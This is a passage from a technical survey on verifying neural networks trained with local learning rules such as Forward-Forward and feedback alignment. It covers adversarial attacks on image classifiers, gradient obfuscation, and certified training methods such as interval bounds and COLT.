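|---|---|---|
| 164,706 | 24.4 | 24.1 |
| 239,266 | 23.4 | 23.1 |
| 484,506 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| 754,386 | 19.6 | 19.3 |
| 4,131,346 | 18.8 | 18.2 |

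With the original algorithm, their convolutional network had an error of 44 to 48 percent. They credit the class groups alone with reducing the error to 27 percent. A 2-bit version of the largest network misclassified 22.3 percent of the images. Storing weights in fewer bits saves memory but doesn't change the number of ReLUs.

The study verifies none of these networks, and the researchers appear not to have published their promised follow-up on verification as of December 2026.

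It is also unclear how local the training is. Ortiz Torres and colleagues warn that blocks must stay limited in size, or the method could revert to traditional backpropagation. They expect independent training to stop unstable gradients from spreading, yet they report that training the small networks was susceptible to gradients spreading through the whole network.

### What a verifier has to bound

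How hard a Forward-Forward network is to verify depends heavily on its design:

| Network | Readout | Operations besides weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Aerospace Center | Linear layer | None | 1 |
| German Aerospace Center | Goodness of class groups | Squares | 1 |
| Hinton | Linear layer | Squares, square roots, division | 1 |
| Hinton | Total goodness | Squares, square roots, division | 10 |

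Batch normalisation isn't in the table because it uses fixed averages after training. It then only multiplies its input by one constant and adds another, so a verifier can merge it into the next convolution. If the normalisation computes $(x - 2)/4$ and the convolution multiplies the result by 8 and adds 1, together they compute $2x - 3$.

Max pooling adds some work but no new kind of operation, because the larger of two values $a$ and $b$ is $a + \max(0,\; b - a)$, which needs one extra ReLU. The output layer's softmax turns scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the verifier can compare the scores directly.

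With a linear readout, the German Aerospace Center's design is therefore an ordinary convolutional ReLU network. MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, notes in its documentation that β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound part of α,β-CROWN, is complete for networks whose only nonlinear parts are piecewise linear. Engineers could verify the design with the same tools and guarantees as a network trained by backpropagation.

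Batch normalisation can still make proofs harder. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) reports that it loosened the bounds in practice by centring activations around zero, where ReLUs are more likely to be unstable. The effect may be weaker in the German Aerospace Center's networks, which normalise before the convolution rather than directly before the ReLU. Many networks trained by backpropagation also use batch normalisation, so this difficulty doesn't come from local training.

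### Squares in the scores

With a goodness readout, the verifier has to compare sums of squares. Suppose two classes have one unit each, and both units depend on the same unknown $t$ between −1 and 1:

$$a_1 = 3 + t, \qquad a_2 = 1 + t$$

The first class wins if $a_1^2$ is larger than $a_2^2$. The difference is $8 + 4t$, which is at least 4. Interval bounds put $a_1^2$ between 4 and 16 and $a_2^2$ between 0 and 4, so they can't rule out a tie.

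Linear bounds do better. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) uses the fact that the graph of a square curves upward. It lies below the straight line between its endpoints and above every tangent. Here, this gives

$$a_2^2 \le 2a_2, \qquad a_1^2 \ge 6a_1 - 9$$

where the tangent touches the curve at $a_1 = 3$. The difference is then at least $7 + 4t$, which is never less than 3, so the first class wins. A tangent at $a_1 = 2$ gives $6 + 2t$, whose minimum is 4, the exact answer.

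Unlike a ReLU, a square never becomes linear when the verifier splits its range. Each halving of the range shrinks the gap between the upper and lower lines to a quarter, so the verifier can get as close to the true answer as needed. But if two classes can tie exactly, the verifier might keep splitting forever.

Current tools can handle squares. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends branch and bound to curved functions, using a precomputed table of good splitting points, and α,β-CROWN includes this method. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark about power grids with quadratic functions, sines and cosines.

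Engineers may be able to avoid the squares by using a linear readout instead of the goodness readout. In the German Aerospace Center's results, the goodness readout was at most 0.8 percentage points more accurate, so the linear one gives up little accuracy for an easier proof. The goodness scores in earlier layers are needed only for training. DeeperForward and Mono-Forward also avoid the squares, because their class scores are already linear in the activations.

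### Dividing by the length

To bound Hinton's division by the length, a verifier has to relax the squares, the square root of their sum, the reciprocal of that root and a multiplication. Each relaxation can add error.

The reciprocal causes the most trouble when the length can be close to zero. Suppose a layer has two units whose activations both lie between 0.1 and 1.9. The length of the activation vector is then between 0.14 and 2.69. If the verifier bounds the activations and the length separately, its upper bound on a unit's normalised value is 1.9 divided by 0.14, or about 13, even though the true value can never exceed 1.

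A verifier can impose that limit directly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a similar limit for layer normalisation, a related operation in transformers that subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. In a layer with $d$ units, no normalised value can be larger than $\sqrt{d-1}$. Such limits stop the bounds from becoming extremely large but discard the relationship between units. If a verifier uses only the limits of 0 and 1 on each of 2,000 units, its upper bound on the length of the activation vector is about 45, while the true length is always 1.

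*Robustness Verification for Transformers* measured how this kind of division affects verification in small networks that classified reviews as positive or negative. The researchers computed how far the numbers representing one word could move before the proof failed, and compared this with the distance to the nearest real word that changed the prediction. For a one-layer network on Yelp reviews, the provable distance averaged 48 percent of the distance to that word without the division and about 0.1 percent with it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.5 and 91.7 percent.

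Verifiers have improved since 2020, but layer normalisation is still awkward for them to handle. Ladner and colleagues note that the vision transformers in the 2026 competition use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation.

Forward-Forward training may make the bounds worse because it lowers the goodness of wrongly labelled inputs, which also shortens their activation vectors. Some of the difficulty would come from the network's real sensitivity, since dividing by a length of 0.1 can make a small change in the activations ten times larger.

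If the layers added no constants to their weighted sums, a verifier could skip most of the divisions. Halving the input to a ReLU layer without constants halves its output, so an earlier division makes no difference once a later layer divides by the length again. But Forward-Forward networks can have large constants. *Emergent Representations in Networks Trained with the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Tosato, Basile and colleagues, 2025) reports an average constant of −1.66 in the second layer of one MNIST network, compared with almost zero under backpropagation.

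### Comparing a run for every label

When Hinton's network runs once per candidate label, proving robustness means showing that the right label keeps the highest total goodness for every allowed change to the image. Hinton's MNIST network has 8,000 hidden units, so the ten runs involve 80,000 ReLUs. The verifier can instead compare the right label with one wrong label at a time, which takes nine proofs with 16,000 ReLUs each.

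The two runs in each comparison use the same weights and the same altered image, and the proof has to use this fact. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one unit outputs $3 + t$ with the right label and $1 + t$ with the wrong one. If the verifier bounds each run separately, it finds only that the right label's goodness is at least 4 and the wrong label's is at most 4, so the proof fails. If it keeps track of $t$ across both runs, it can show that the right label always leads by at least 4.

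Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, couldn't describe several runs of one network. Engineers could get around this by building one larger network from copies of the original. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, removes this restriction and that the tools could handle most benchmarks written in it.

Some readouts add further operations. Tosato and colleagues use softmax to convert each layer's goodness values into probabilities before combining the layers. The label with the highest total goodness may not have the highest total probability, so the verifier can't skip softmax here and has to bound exponentials and more divisions.

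### Small size or local training?

The German Aerospace Center's networks may be harder to verify than their small number of parameters suggests, because convolution reuses its weights across the image. If the first layer of the smallest network keeps the image's 32 by 32 resolution, its 50 channels contain 51,200 ReLUs, compared with 300 in an entire ACAS Xu network.

The competition's results on larger networks don't show that the networks of Ortiz Torres and colleagues would be easy to verify either. According to Ladner and colleagues, the designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark trained its networks, which have millions of parameters, using a verifier's linear bounds. Ortiz Torres and colleagues describe no such training, so their networks could be harder to verify despite being smaller.

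They also don't compare their networks with versions trained by backpropagation. Training each of the five architectures both ways would separate the effect of the training method from the effect of size. Also training each one by backpropagation on the goodness objective would show whether any difference came from the objective or from training each layer locally.

### Are the layers easier to inspect?

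In the German Aerospace Center's networks, the class groups give each layer its own ten scores, so an engineer can see at which layer the right class first scores highest. Ortiz Torres and colleagues suggest that each class develops a set of filters that other classes don't directly share.

However, the groups for different classes appear to be connected. If every channel takes input from all the channels in the layer below, the convolutions in the largest network need about 3.95 million parameters, close to its total of 4.13 million. Ten separate paths, one for each class, would need far fewer. A proof about one class's score would therefore still have to cover the other classes' channels in earlier layers.

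Layer scores may also be poor predictors of the final answer. Adamson (2025), in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm: Characterizing Training Behavior*, trained 300 networks on MNIST, with 2 to 32 hidden layers of 100 or 1,000 units each. Adamson measured each layer's accuracy as how often its goodness was on the correct side of the threshold for correctly and wrongly labelled images. Deeper layers took longer to reach 70 percent accuracy. The number of layers after a given layer didn't affect how long it took, as expected when later layers can't influence earlier ones.

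The network's overall accuracy correlated more strongly with the early layers than with the deep ones, especially when the layers were wide. But these correlations combine measurements from all 30 epochs of training, during which most accuracies rise together, so they don't show whether a low score at one layer can predict a mistake on a particular image. Which layers are most informative may also depend on the network. Ortiz Torres and colleagues use the last two layers for their readout because, in earlier work they cite, the first layers of more complex networks were unnecessary or even harmful for prediction.

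Tosato and colleagues looked at individual units. They trained networks with three hidden layers in three ways: Forward-Forward, backpropagation on the goodness objective, and backpropagation on the usual classification loss. They scored how sparse each layer's activations were, from 0 if all units were equally active to 1 if only one was active. The averages on MNIST were:

| Training | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
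|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-Forward | 0.922 | 0.813 | 0.618 |
| Backpropagation on goodness | 0.895 | 0.747 | 0.131 |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 0.315 | 0.193 | 0.225 |

In the sparse layers, each class activated its own small group of units. In the first layer, a group contained on average 3.7 percent of the units with Forward-Forward and 8.6 percent with backpropagation on the goodness objective. Both methods produce these groups and ordinary backpropagation doesn't, so the goodness objective causes them, not local training. Local training seems to matter in the third layer, which stayed sparse only with Forward-Forward. Engineers can also get sparse activations without local training by adding a penalty on activity to ordinary backpropagation.

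A Forward-Forward network can show a clear pattern of active units for a class it was never trained on. Tosato and colleagues trained these networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, leaving out a different one of the ten classes each time. In all ten cases, the missing class still activated a distinct group of units, though more weakly. Some of these groups shared units with those for similar-looking clothes. An engineer who saw such a response to sandals could easily assume that the network had been trained on them.

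Sparse activations would help a verifier only if the inactive units stayed inactive for every input in the region being checked. A unit with a weighted sum of −0.01 is off, but a tiny change to the image could turn it on. Tosato and colleagues found that Forward-Forward keeps units off mainly through large negative biases, while backpropagation on goodness does so mainly through the weights. The two methods could therefore produce different numbers of unstable ReLUs, but Tosato and colleagues did not count them.

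## Are locally trained networks harder to fool?

If an image has an adversarial example within distance $\varepsilon$, no sound verifier can prove that the network is robust within that distance of the image, however tight its bounds. So a training method that made networks resist small changes to their inputs would give a verifier more true properties to prove. Several researchers have reported such resistance in networks trained without ordinary backpropagation. Most of their evidence comes from attacks, which search for adversarial examples.

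Attacks can overestimate a network's robustness by missing adversarial examples, while verifiers can underestimate it by failing to prove true properties. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right. An attack finds adversarial examples for 40 of the 90, and a verifier proves local robustness for 25 of the rest. The share of images that are both correctly classified and robust is between 25 percent, the certified accuracy, and 50 percent, the accuracy under attack. The other 25 images that withstood the attack are unresolved. A weaker attack that succeeded on only 10 images would raise the upper figure to 80 percent, although the network would be no harder to fool.

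### The 2019 result on MNIST

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport* (Akrout, 2019) compared backpropagation with feedback alignment, which sends the error back through fixed random matrices instead of the network's own weights. Akrout trained a small convolutional network each way and attacked both with three methods. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes how the loss depends on each pixel and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The other two took ten smaller steps. On MNIST, the feedback-alignment network kept 98 percent accuracy under attack, while the backpropagation network fell to 0.03 percent. Akrout concluded that training with feedback alignment can provide "actual robustness".

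Other results in the same paper suggest that the attack was failing. Adversarial examples made from the backpropagation network did fool the feedback-alignment network. The accuracy also stayed at about 97 percent for every $\varepsilon$ up to 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can get much more than a tenth of the digits right. Adversarial examples must therefore have existed for most of the images at that distance, but the attack did not find them.

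On CIFAR-10 the gap was smaller. The feedback-alignment network lost accuracy as $\varepsilon$ grew, though more slowly than the backpropagation network.

### Following the wrong gradient

Akrout attacked the feedback-alignment network with gradients computed the way its training computed them, through the random matrices. A small example shows why this can fail. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one score:

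$$a = \max(0,\; x_1), \qquad b = \max(0,\; x_2), \qquad y = a - b$$

It predicts the first class if $y$ is positive. At the input $(0.6, 0.4)$ the score is 0.2. An attacker can move each input by 0.15 and tries to push the score below zero. Feedback alignment would replace the output weights, 1 and −1, with random numbers in the backward pass:

| Output weights in the backward pass | New input | New score |
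|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 (the true weights) | (0.45, 0.55) | −0.1 |
| 1 and 1 (random) | (0.45, 0.25) | 0.2 |
| −1 and 1 (random) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 |

All three rows use the same network, but only the attack that uses the true weights fools it. One of the random choices leaves the score unchanged, and the other raises it.

This is gradient obfuscation, in which a network appears robust because the attack follows a misleading gradient. The finished network runs on its forward weights alone, without the random matrices used in training. Anyone who has those weights can compute the true gradient with standard software, however the network was trained.

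Random matrices are good enough for training but not for an attack. *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms* (Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout, 2021) explains that the forward weights gradually align with the random ones during training, which makes the error signal useful. But the alignment can remain poor. Akrout cites an earlier finding that in two ResNets the weight updates from feedback alignment stayed more than 80 degrees away from the true gradient in most layers. A small step at 80 degrees to the gradient changes the loss only 17 percent as much as a step of the same length along it. Training can make up for this over many thousands of steps, but an attack has only a handful of steps and can't change the input by more than $\varepsilon$.

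### Attacks that use no gradient

One way to detect obfuscation is to attack the network without using gradients. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout tested ResNet-20 networks, trained on CIFAR-10, against four gradient-based attacks and two that need only the network's outputs. Of those two, the Square attack tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to a mistake. The second attack changes between one and five pixels by any amount.

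Under the gradient-based attacks, networks trained with feedback alignment and direct feedback alignment lost little accuracy, while the backpropagation network lost a lot. The study also tested sign-symmetry methods, which keep the signs of the true weights in the backward pass but change their magnitudes. Among these, the methods with noisier gradients kept more accuracy, as we would expect if obfuscated gradients were weakening the attacks. Under the Square attack, none of the alternatives did better than backpropagation.

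Feedback alignment and the sign-symmetry methods, however, resisted the few-pixel attack better than backpropagation did. Obfuscation can't explain this because the attack uses no gradients. The benefit against changes of this kind may be real, but both gradient-free attacks were run on only 500 images. Feedback alignment networks also misclassified 30 to 32 percent of unaltered images, compared with 9 to 10 percent for backpropagation, so they could be both correct and robust on at most about 70 percent of images.

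Berriche, Adjal and Baghdadi (2025), in *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners*, tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by starting from networks pretrained with backpropagation and using sign symmetry only to adapt them to a new task. Under FGSM and projected gradient descent attacks, these networks were up to 72 percentage points more accurate than ones adapted with backpropagation. Under two attacks that use no gradients, no training method was consistently better. For example, under one of these attacks on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 was 9 percent accurate when adapted with backpropagation and between 6 and 19 percent accurate when adapted with the three versions of sign symmetry.

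Berriche and colleagues attribute the gains to approximate gradients that hide the exact ones from the attacker, and they suggest designing attacks specifically for these training methods. Their results may also be based on very few images. They say they tested attacks on 5,000 images per dataset, but nearly every accuracy in their tables is a multiple of 1/32, as it would be with samples of 32 images. A difference of 10 percentage points would then amount to about three images.

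### Attacking with the true gradient

The alternatives to backpropagation described so far all carry an error back from the output, so none of them is layer-local. *Toward Spiking Neural Network Local Learning Modules Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Lin and Sengupta, 2025) compares backpropagation, feedback alignment, direct feedback alignment and a local-error method, which is layer-local. In the local-error method, each layer learns to make the output of its own fixed random readout match a target.

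Most of their networks were spiking networks, whose units send pulses over several time steps. They tested a feed-forward type and a recurrent type, in which each layer also receives its own pulses from the previous step. They also trained ordinary, non-spiking versions. On MNIST, every network classified between 97.9 and 99.5 percent of unaltered images correctly. The accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, were:

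| Training | Spiking, feed-forward | Spiking, recurrent | Non-spiking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 74.5 | 76.6 | 74.4 |
| Feedback alignment | 71.2 | 73.2 | 71.1 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 68.2 | 70.1 | 68.3 |
| Local error | 63.2 | 64.7 | 64.6 |

Lin and Sengupta first attacked each network with gradients computed by its own training rule. Under these naive attacks, the three alternatives to backpropagation lost less of their accuracy, especially on CIFAR-10. To find out why, they replaced the true weights with random matrices in more and more layers of the backward pass. This weakened the attack, though the effect levelled off at four layers.

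With direct feedback alignment and local error, the naive attack has a further weakness because the only forward weights it uses are the first layer's. For the local-error network, the attack therefore targets the first layer's own readout, which may have little to do with the class the whole network predicts.

Their remedy, which they call a hybrid attack, is to copy the trained weights into a network of the same design that computes gradients by backpropagation, then use adversarial examples made with the copy to attack the original. This was the strongest attack they tried on both datasets. It was also stronger than the naive version when the attacker took three steps instead of one, when the attacker had to train a stand-in network without seeing the target's weights, and when the networks were non-spiking.

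Non-spiking networks give the cleanest test because the hybrid attack can follow their true gradient, since its copy computes exactly the same function as the original. A spiking unit either fires or doesn't, so its output has no useful slope, and both training and attacks have to use a smooth substitute. Even the hybrid attack therefore follows an approximate gradient in a spiking network. Lin and Sengupta found that the hybrid attack did more damage to non-spiking networks. They say this is because the spiking networks' all-or-nothing signals dampen small changes, but the approximate gradient could account for some of the difference.

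It is less clear whether local training helps against the hybrid attack. In their conclusion, Lin and Sengupta limit their claim of better robustness for the methods with random matrices to the naive attacks. Their measure also favours less accurate networks, because it divides the accuracy lost by the accuracy before the attack. If an attack left both non-spiking CIFAR-10 networks at 20 percent accuracy, the measured loss would be 73 percent for backpropagation and 69 percent for local error. The local-error network would look more robust, even though both networks would classify the same share of altered images correctly.

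### Could other mechanisms make a network robust?

The best evidence for an alternative to backpropagation concerns equilibrium propagation, which trains networks with connections in both directions between neighbouring layers. The image stays fixed while the layers keep updating one another until their activations settle, and the settled output gives the class. In training, a second phase nudges the output towards the right answer, and each weight changes according to the activity of the layers it connects. Although these weight changes are local to each connection, the method is not layer-local in the sense used here, because the feedback connections carry information from the output to every layer.

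In *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?*, Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024) expected the settling process to help, because a slightly altered image might still settle into the same state. They tested networks with four convolutional layers. Averaged over four kinds of attack and all attack strengths, robustness on CIFAR-10 was 0.58 with equilibrium propagation and 0.43 with backpropagation. Networks trained on adversarial examples scored 0.60 to 0.61. The equilibrium networks did best on images with every type of natural corruption except changes in contrast.

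Obfuscation probably doesn't explain these results. Mansingh and colleagues computed exact gradients through the settling process and checked that letting the network settle for more than about 70 steps did not strengthen the attack. They also ran the Square attack on 600 images. But the comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because the backpropagation network had no feedback connections and used batch normalisation. Training the same two-way network by backpropagation through its settling steps would show whether the robustness comes from the training or the architecture.

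Settling into a stable state does not seem to be enough to make a network robust. Mansingh and colleagues note that researchers had hoped it would be for deep equilibrium models, which also settle, but that these turned out not to be robust without adversarial training or other techniques. Settling also makes a network harder to verify, because 70 updates of four layers amount to 280 layers when written out as an ordinary chain, and the verifier's bounds can loosen at each one.

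Predictive coding also uses a settling process. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the network adjusts its activations to reduce the prediction errors. Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024), in *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, used such a network to alter each image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. They made adversarial examples from MNIST images with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for very small changes that produce a chosen mistake. A convolutional classifier's error rate on these examples fell from 74 to 12 percent. For three other attacks, including FGSM and projected gradient descent, the average error rate fell only from 22 to 16 percent.

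The Carlini–Wagner attack may be easier to undo because its changes are so small. Its examples tend to lie just past the point where the predicted class changes, so a slight alteration can move them back. Ganjidoost and Orchard generated every attack against the classifier alone, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an attacker knew about the first network and computed gradients through both. The classifier itself was trained by ordinary backpropagation, so the experiment tested the first network as a filter and did not test a locally trained classifier.

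Hebbian learning is more local than any of these. It changes each weight according to the activity of the two units that the weight connects, without labels or error signals. In *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) trained networks this way, fixing each layer before starting the next, and reached 80.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adding a conventionally trained output layer. They cite a 2021 study that found that a version with one hidden layer was significantly more robust to noise and adversarial attacks. Their summary doesn't describe the attacks, so we can't tell from it whether obfuscation played a part. The one-layer version also classifies harder images poorly, with 43.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 55.7 percent for backpropagation.

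*A More Biologically Plausible Local Learning Rule for ANNs* (Gupta, 2020) tested another rule that sends no errors backward. On tasks such as telling a handwritten 0 from a 1, the resulting networks usually kept more accuracy under FGSM than those trained with backpropagation. FGSM takes a single step from the original image, so it can miss an adversarial example when the gradient changes direction along the way. Gupta used no stronger attack and describes the result only as a possible advantage.

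### Testing a Forward-Forward network

Published attack results are much harder to find for Forward-Forward itself. A software project listed by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code, set out to attack a Forward-Forward network and measure the effect of adversarial training. The experiments described above also rely on attacks, so none of them measures certified accuracy for a locally trained network.

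Forward-Forward uses no random backward matrices, but an attack on it could still go wrong, for example because layer-local training code usually blocks gradients between layers. If an attacker reuses that code and starts from the final output, the gradient never reaches the image. With no gradient to follow, FGSM returns the image unchanged, so the network appears perfectly robust.

The training loss can also hide the gradient. For a correctly labelled example with goodness $g$ and threshold $\theta$, the slope of the loss is

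$$\frac{d}{dg}\ln\left(1 + e^{\theta - g}\right) = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{g - \theta}}$$

If the goodness is 110 above the threshold, which is possible when a layer sums the squares of 2,000 activations, the slope is about $-2 \times 10^{-48}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the attack again has no direction to follow. An attacker can avoid both problems by targeting the quantity that decides the class. For Hinton's network, that means raising a wrong label's total goodness relative to the right label's, passing gradients through every layer and using the same altered image for both labels.

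A misleading gradient could make a verifier's search for counterexamples less effective, but it couldn't lead a sound verifier to prove a false property. A verifier and a true-gradient attack could both be run on the German Aerospace Center's smaller networks and on the same networks trained by backpropagation. The verifier would put a lower limit on each network's robustness, and the attack would put an upper limit on it.

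## Which training methods do make proofs easier?

The same architecture can be almost impossible to verify after one kind of training and mostly verifiable after another. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained two copies of a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The first copy used adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the resulting images correctly. The second used certified training, which optimises bounds that a verifier can prove. De Palma then ran the same verifier on both for up to 600 seconds per image, allowing each colour value to change by at most 2 steps out of 255. The results in percent were:

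| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy (first 500 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2 |
| Certified | 81.6 | 70.7 | 64.4 |

The first network resisted attacks slightly better, yet the verifier proved almost nothing about it. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the second network was 7 points less accurate and learned partly by imitating the first. But the lower accuracy can't explain a 63-point increase in proofs.

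### Training on the worst case in a box

Certified training computes the loss from the worst scores that a verifier can't rule out for any allowed change to an image, rather than from the network's scores for the image itself. Most current methods compute these worst scores with interval bounds.

The allowed inputs form a box with centre $\mu$ and radius $r$, which lists the largest possible change to each value. A layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns them into

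$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with every minus sign removed. A ReLU's output then lies between $\max(0, \mu' - r')$ and $\max(0, \mu' + r')$. The midpoint and half-width of that range are the centre and radius for the next layer. At the output, the method takes the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest for every other class, and computes the usual loss from those. Fan and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, note that the result is an upper limit on the loss anywhere in the box and that the bounds take only two forward passes.

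A small example shows how this changes the weights. Suppose the input is $x = 1$ and can change by up to 0.3 in either direction. A network computes $a = \max(0, 3x)$ and $b = \max(0, 2x)$, and the right class leads by $a - b$. For positive $x$ the lead equals $x$, so it never falls below 0.7. But $a$ can change by 0.9 and $b$ by 0.6, and the interval method adds these to get 1.5. Its lower bound on the lead is therefore $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, and the proof fails. A second network with $a = \max(0, x)$ and $b = 0$ has the same lead for every positive $x$, but its interval bound is exactly 0.7.

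If the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-\text{lead}})$, both networks have an ordinary loss of 0.31, but the worst-case loss is 0.97 for the first and 0.40 for the second. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between them, while certified training favours the second, whose weights don't rely on large values cancelling out.

Tight bounds alone are not enough. Fan and Li give the extreme case of a ReLU network with only positive weights. Every output then rises with every input, so interval bounds on each output are exact, but such a network can't represent most useful classifiers.

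Training on the full box from the start is unstable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, recount that the original method widened the box gradually over hundreds of epochs, and that later work shortened this schedule with better starting weights and an extra penalty. Many recent methods also mix two losses:

$$(1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{interval}}$$

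The true worst-case loss is at least the attack's loss and at most the interval loss. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between these two losses, and it can be very small. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. As they lowered $\alpha$, ordinary accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

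Networks trained on a mixture still need a thorough verifier. For one CIFAR-10 network trained with MTL-IBP, which uses this formula, linear bounds proved 51.4 percent of images robust, while branch and bound proved 63.2 percent.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) found that training with tighter bounds usually produced worse networks than training with interval bounds, the loosest of the common choices. When the researchers trained the same MNIST network with several kinds of bounds, interval bounds gave a certified accuracy of 86.8 percent, and two kinds of linear bounds gave about 70 percent.

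Jovanović and colleagues prove that a method with strictly tighter bounds would do at least as well if training always found the best weights. When such a method does worse, it must be because training fails to find them. One reason is that some tighter bounds change abruptly when the weights change slightly.

In CROWN, an ancestor of α,β-CROWN, a small weight change can make a bound jump. For an unstable ReLU whose input $z$ ranges from $l$ to $u$, CROWN uses 0 as the linear lower bound if $-l$ is at least $u$, and $z$ otherwise. With a range from −1.01 to 1, the lower bound is 0. If a small weight change shifts the range to −1 to 1.01, the lower bound becomes $z$, which is −1 at the bottom of the range. The loss can jump as a result, and the gradient just before the jump doesn't reflect it. Other tight bounds are continuous but depend on the weights in such a complicated way that gradient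 steps become unreliable. Interval bounds have neither problem.

The pattern has exceptions. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) found that training with tighter bounds produced better networks when changes to the input were measured by Euclidean distance, and on CIFAR-10 when each input value could change by at most 2/255. The best method in those cases was from Wong and Kolter's (2017) *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. Their method replaces the set of possible activations with a larger convex set and trains on the resulting linear program. The program's dual can be written as a deep network, which makes the bound practical to compute during training.

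The success of training with interval bounds also helps when layers are checked separately. The simplest way to specify what one layer guarantees to the next is a box, which gives a range for each value passed between them. Training on interval bounds makes each box fit the layer's possible outputs more closely.

### Keeping ReLUs on one side of zero

Certified training can also target the unstable ReLUs directly. Xiao and colleagues did this in 2019 by adding a penalty to adversarial training. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, write the penalty for a ReLU whose input lies between $l$ and $u$ as

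$$\tanh(1 - l\,u)$$

where $\tanh$ squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The product $l\,u$ is negative exactly when the unit is unstable. A range from −1 to 1 gives a penalty of 0.96, while a range from 0.5 to 2.5 has the same width but a penalty of −0.24. Training therefore pushes each range to one side of zero.

With fewer unstable units, the verifier computes tighter bounds and has fewer cases to check, since each unstable unit can double the number of cases. The network as a whole can still be nonlinear, because a unit can be stably on around one image and stably off around another.

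De Palma and colleagues report that this early method performed worse than later ones. Their own penalty uses the area of the triangle that a verifier puts around an unstable ReLU, which is $-lu/2$. They omit the penalty for images on which an attack has already succeeded, because tight bounds can't help prove a false claim. They also attack the network during training over a region at least 1.6 times as wide as the one they will verify, so that it classifies images in the smaller region with some margin. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the networks averaged 78.2 percent ordinary accuracy and 62.0 percent certified accuracy.

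### COLT trains in stages

COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training) is the certified training method that most resembles layer-by-layer training. *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) introduced it as a contest between a verifier, which tries to prove robustness, and an adversary, which looks for points where the proof fails.

The first stage is adversarial training of the whole network, with a penalty on unstable ReLUs. COLT then freezes the first layer. For each training image $x$, it computes a zonotope $C_1(x)$ that contains everything the frozen layer can output when the image changes by the allowed amount. An attack searches inside this region for the activations that give the highest loss, and training adjusts all the later layers to reduce it. The next stage freezes the second layer and repeats the process. Leaving out the penalties, the objective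 after freezing $j$ layers is

$$\min_{\theta_{>j}} \;\max_{h \in C_j(x)}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_{>j}(h),\, y\big)$$

averaged over the training examples, where $f_{>j}$ is the rest of the network, $\theta_{>j}$ its weights and $y$ the right class. Each stage begins with the previous stage's loss and blends in the new one.

The attack may find activations that no real image produces. In the earlier example of retrained layers, it would look for the point where $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, and training would lower the output there. The real outputs were already fine, but a verifier that relies on the zonotope can't exclude that point, so the proof fails until the network's output there is also correct.

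In contract terms, the region around the frozen layers' outputs is their guarantee, and the remaining layers learn to behave correctly on inputs from that region. This makes it somewhat easier to find a suitable contract after training.

COLT isn't layer-local, however. In every stage, the error travels back from the output through all the layers that aren't frozen. COLT also trained the first layer on the output error before freezing it, so later layers influenced its features, which doesn't happen in Forward-Forward.

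On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, COLT reached 78.4 percent ordinary accuracy and 60.5 percent certified accuracy, compared with 71.5 and 54.0 percent for the best competing method at the time. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge these results but call COLT relatively hard to deploy because it is complex and trains in stages. Balunovic and Vechev used a different penalty weight and training radius at each stage, so deeper networks have more settings to tune. De Palma and colleagues' method, which trains the whole network at once, got similar results in less than a third of the time.

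A later method, TAPS, also divides the network in two. It uses interval bounds for the first part and attacks for the second, but connects the gradients of the two parts. Melis and colleagues list certified accuracy of up to 64.2 percent for TAPS and a close variant in the same setting. COLT's gains therefore don't seem to depend on training in separate stages.

### Limiting how much each layer can stretch

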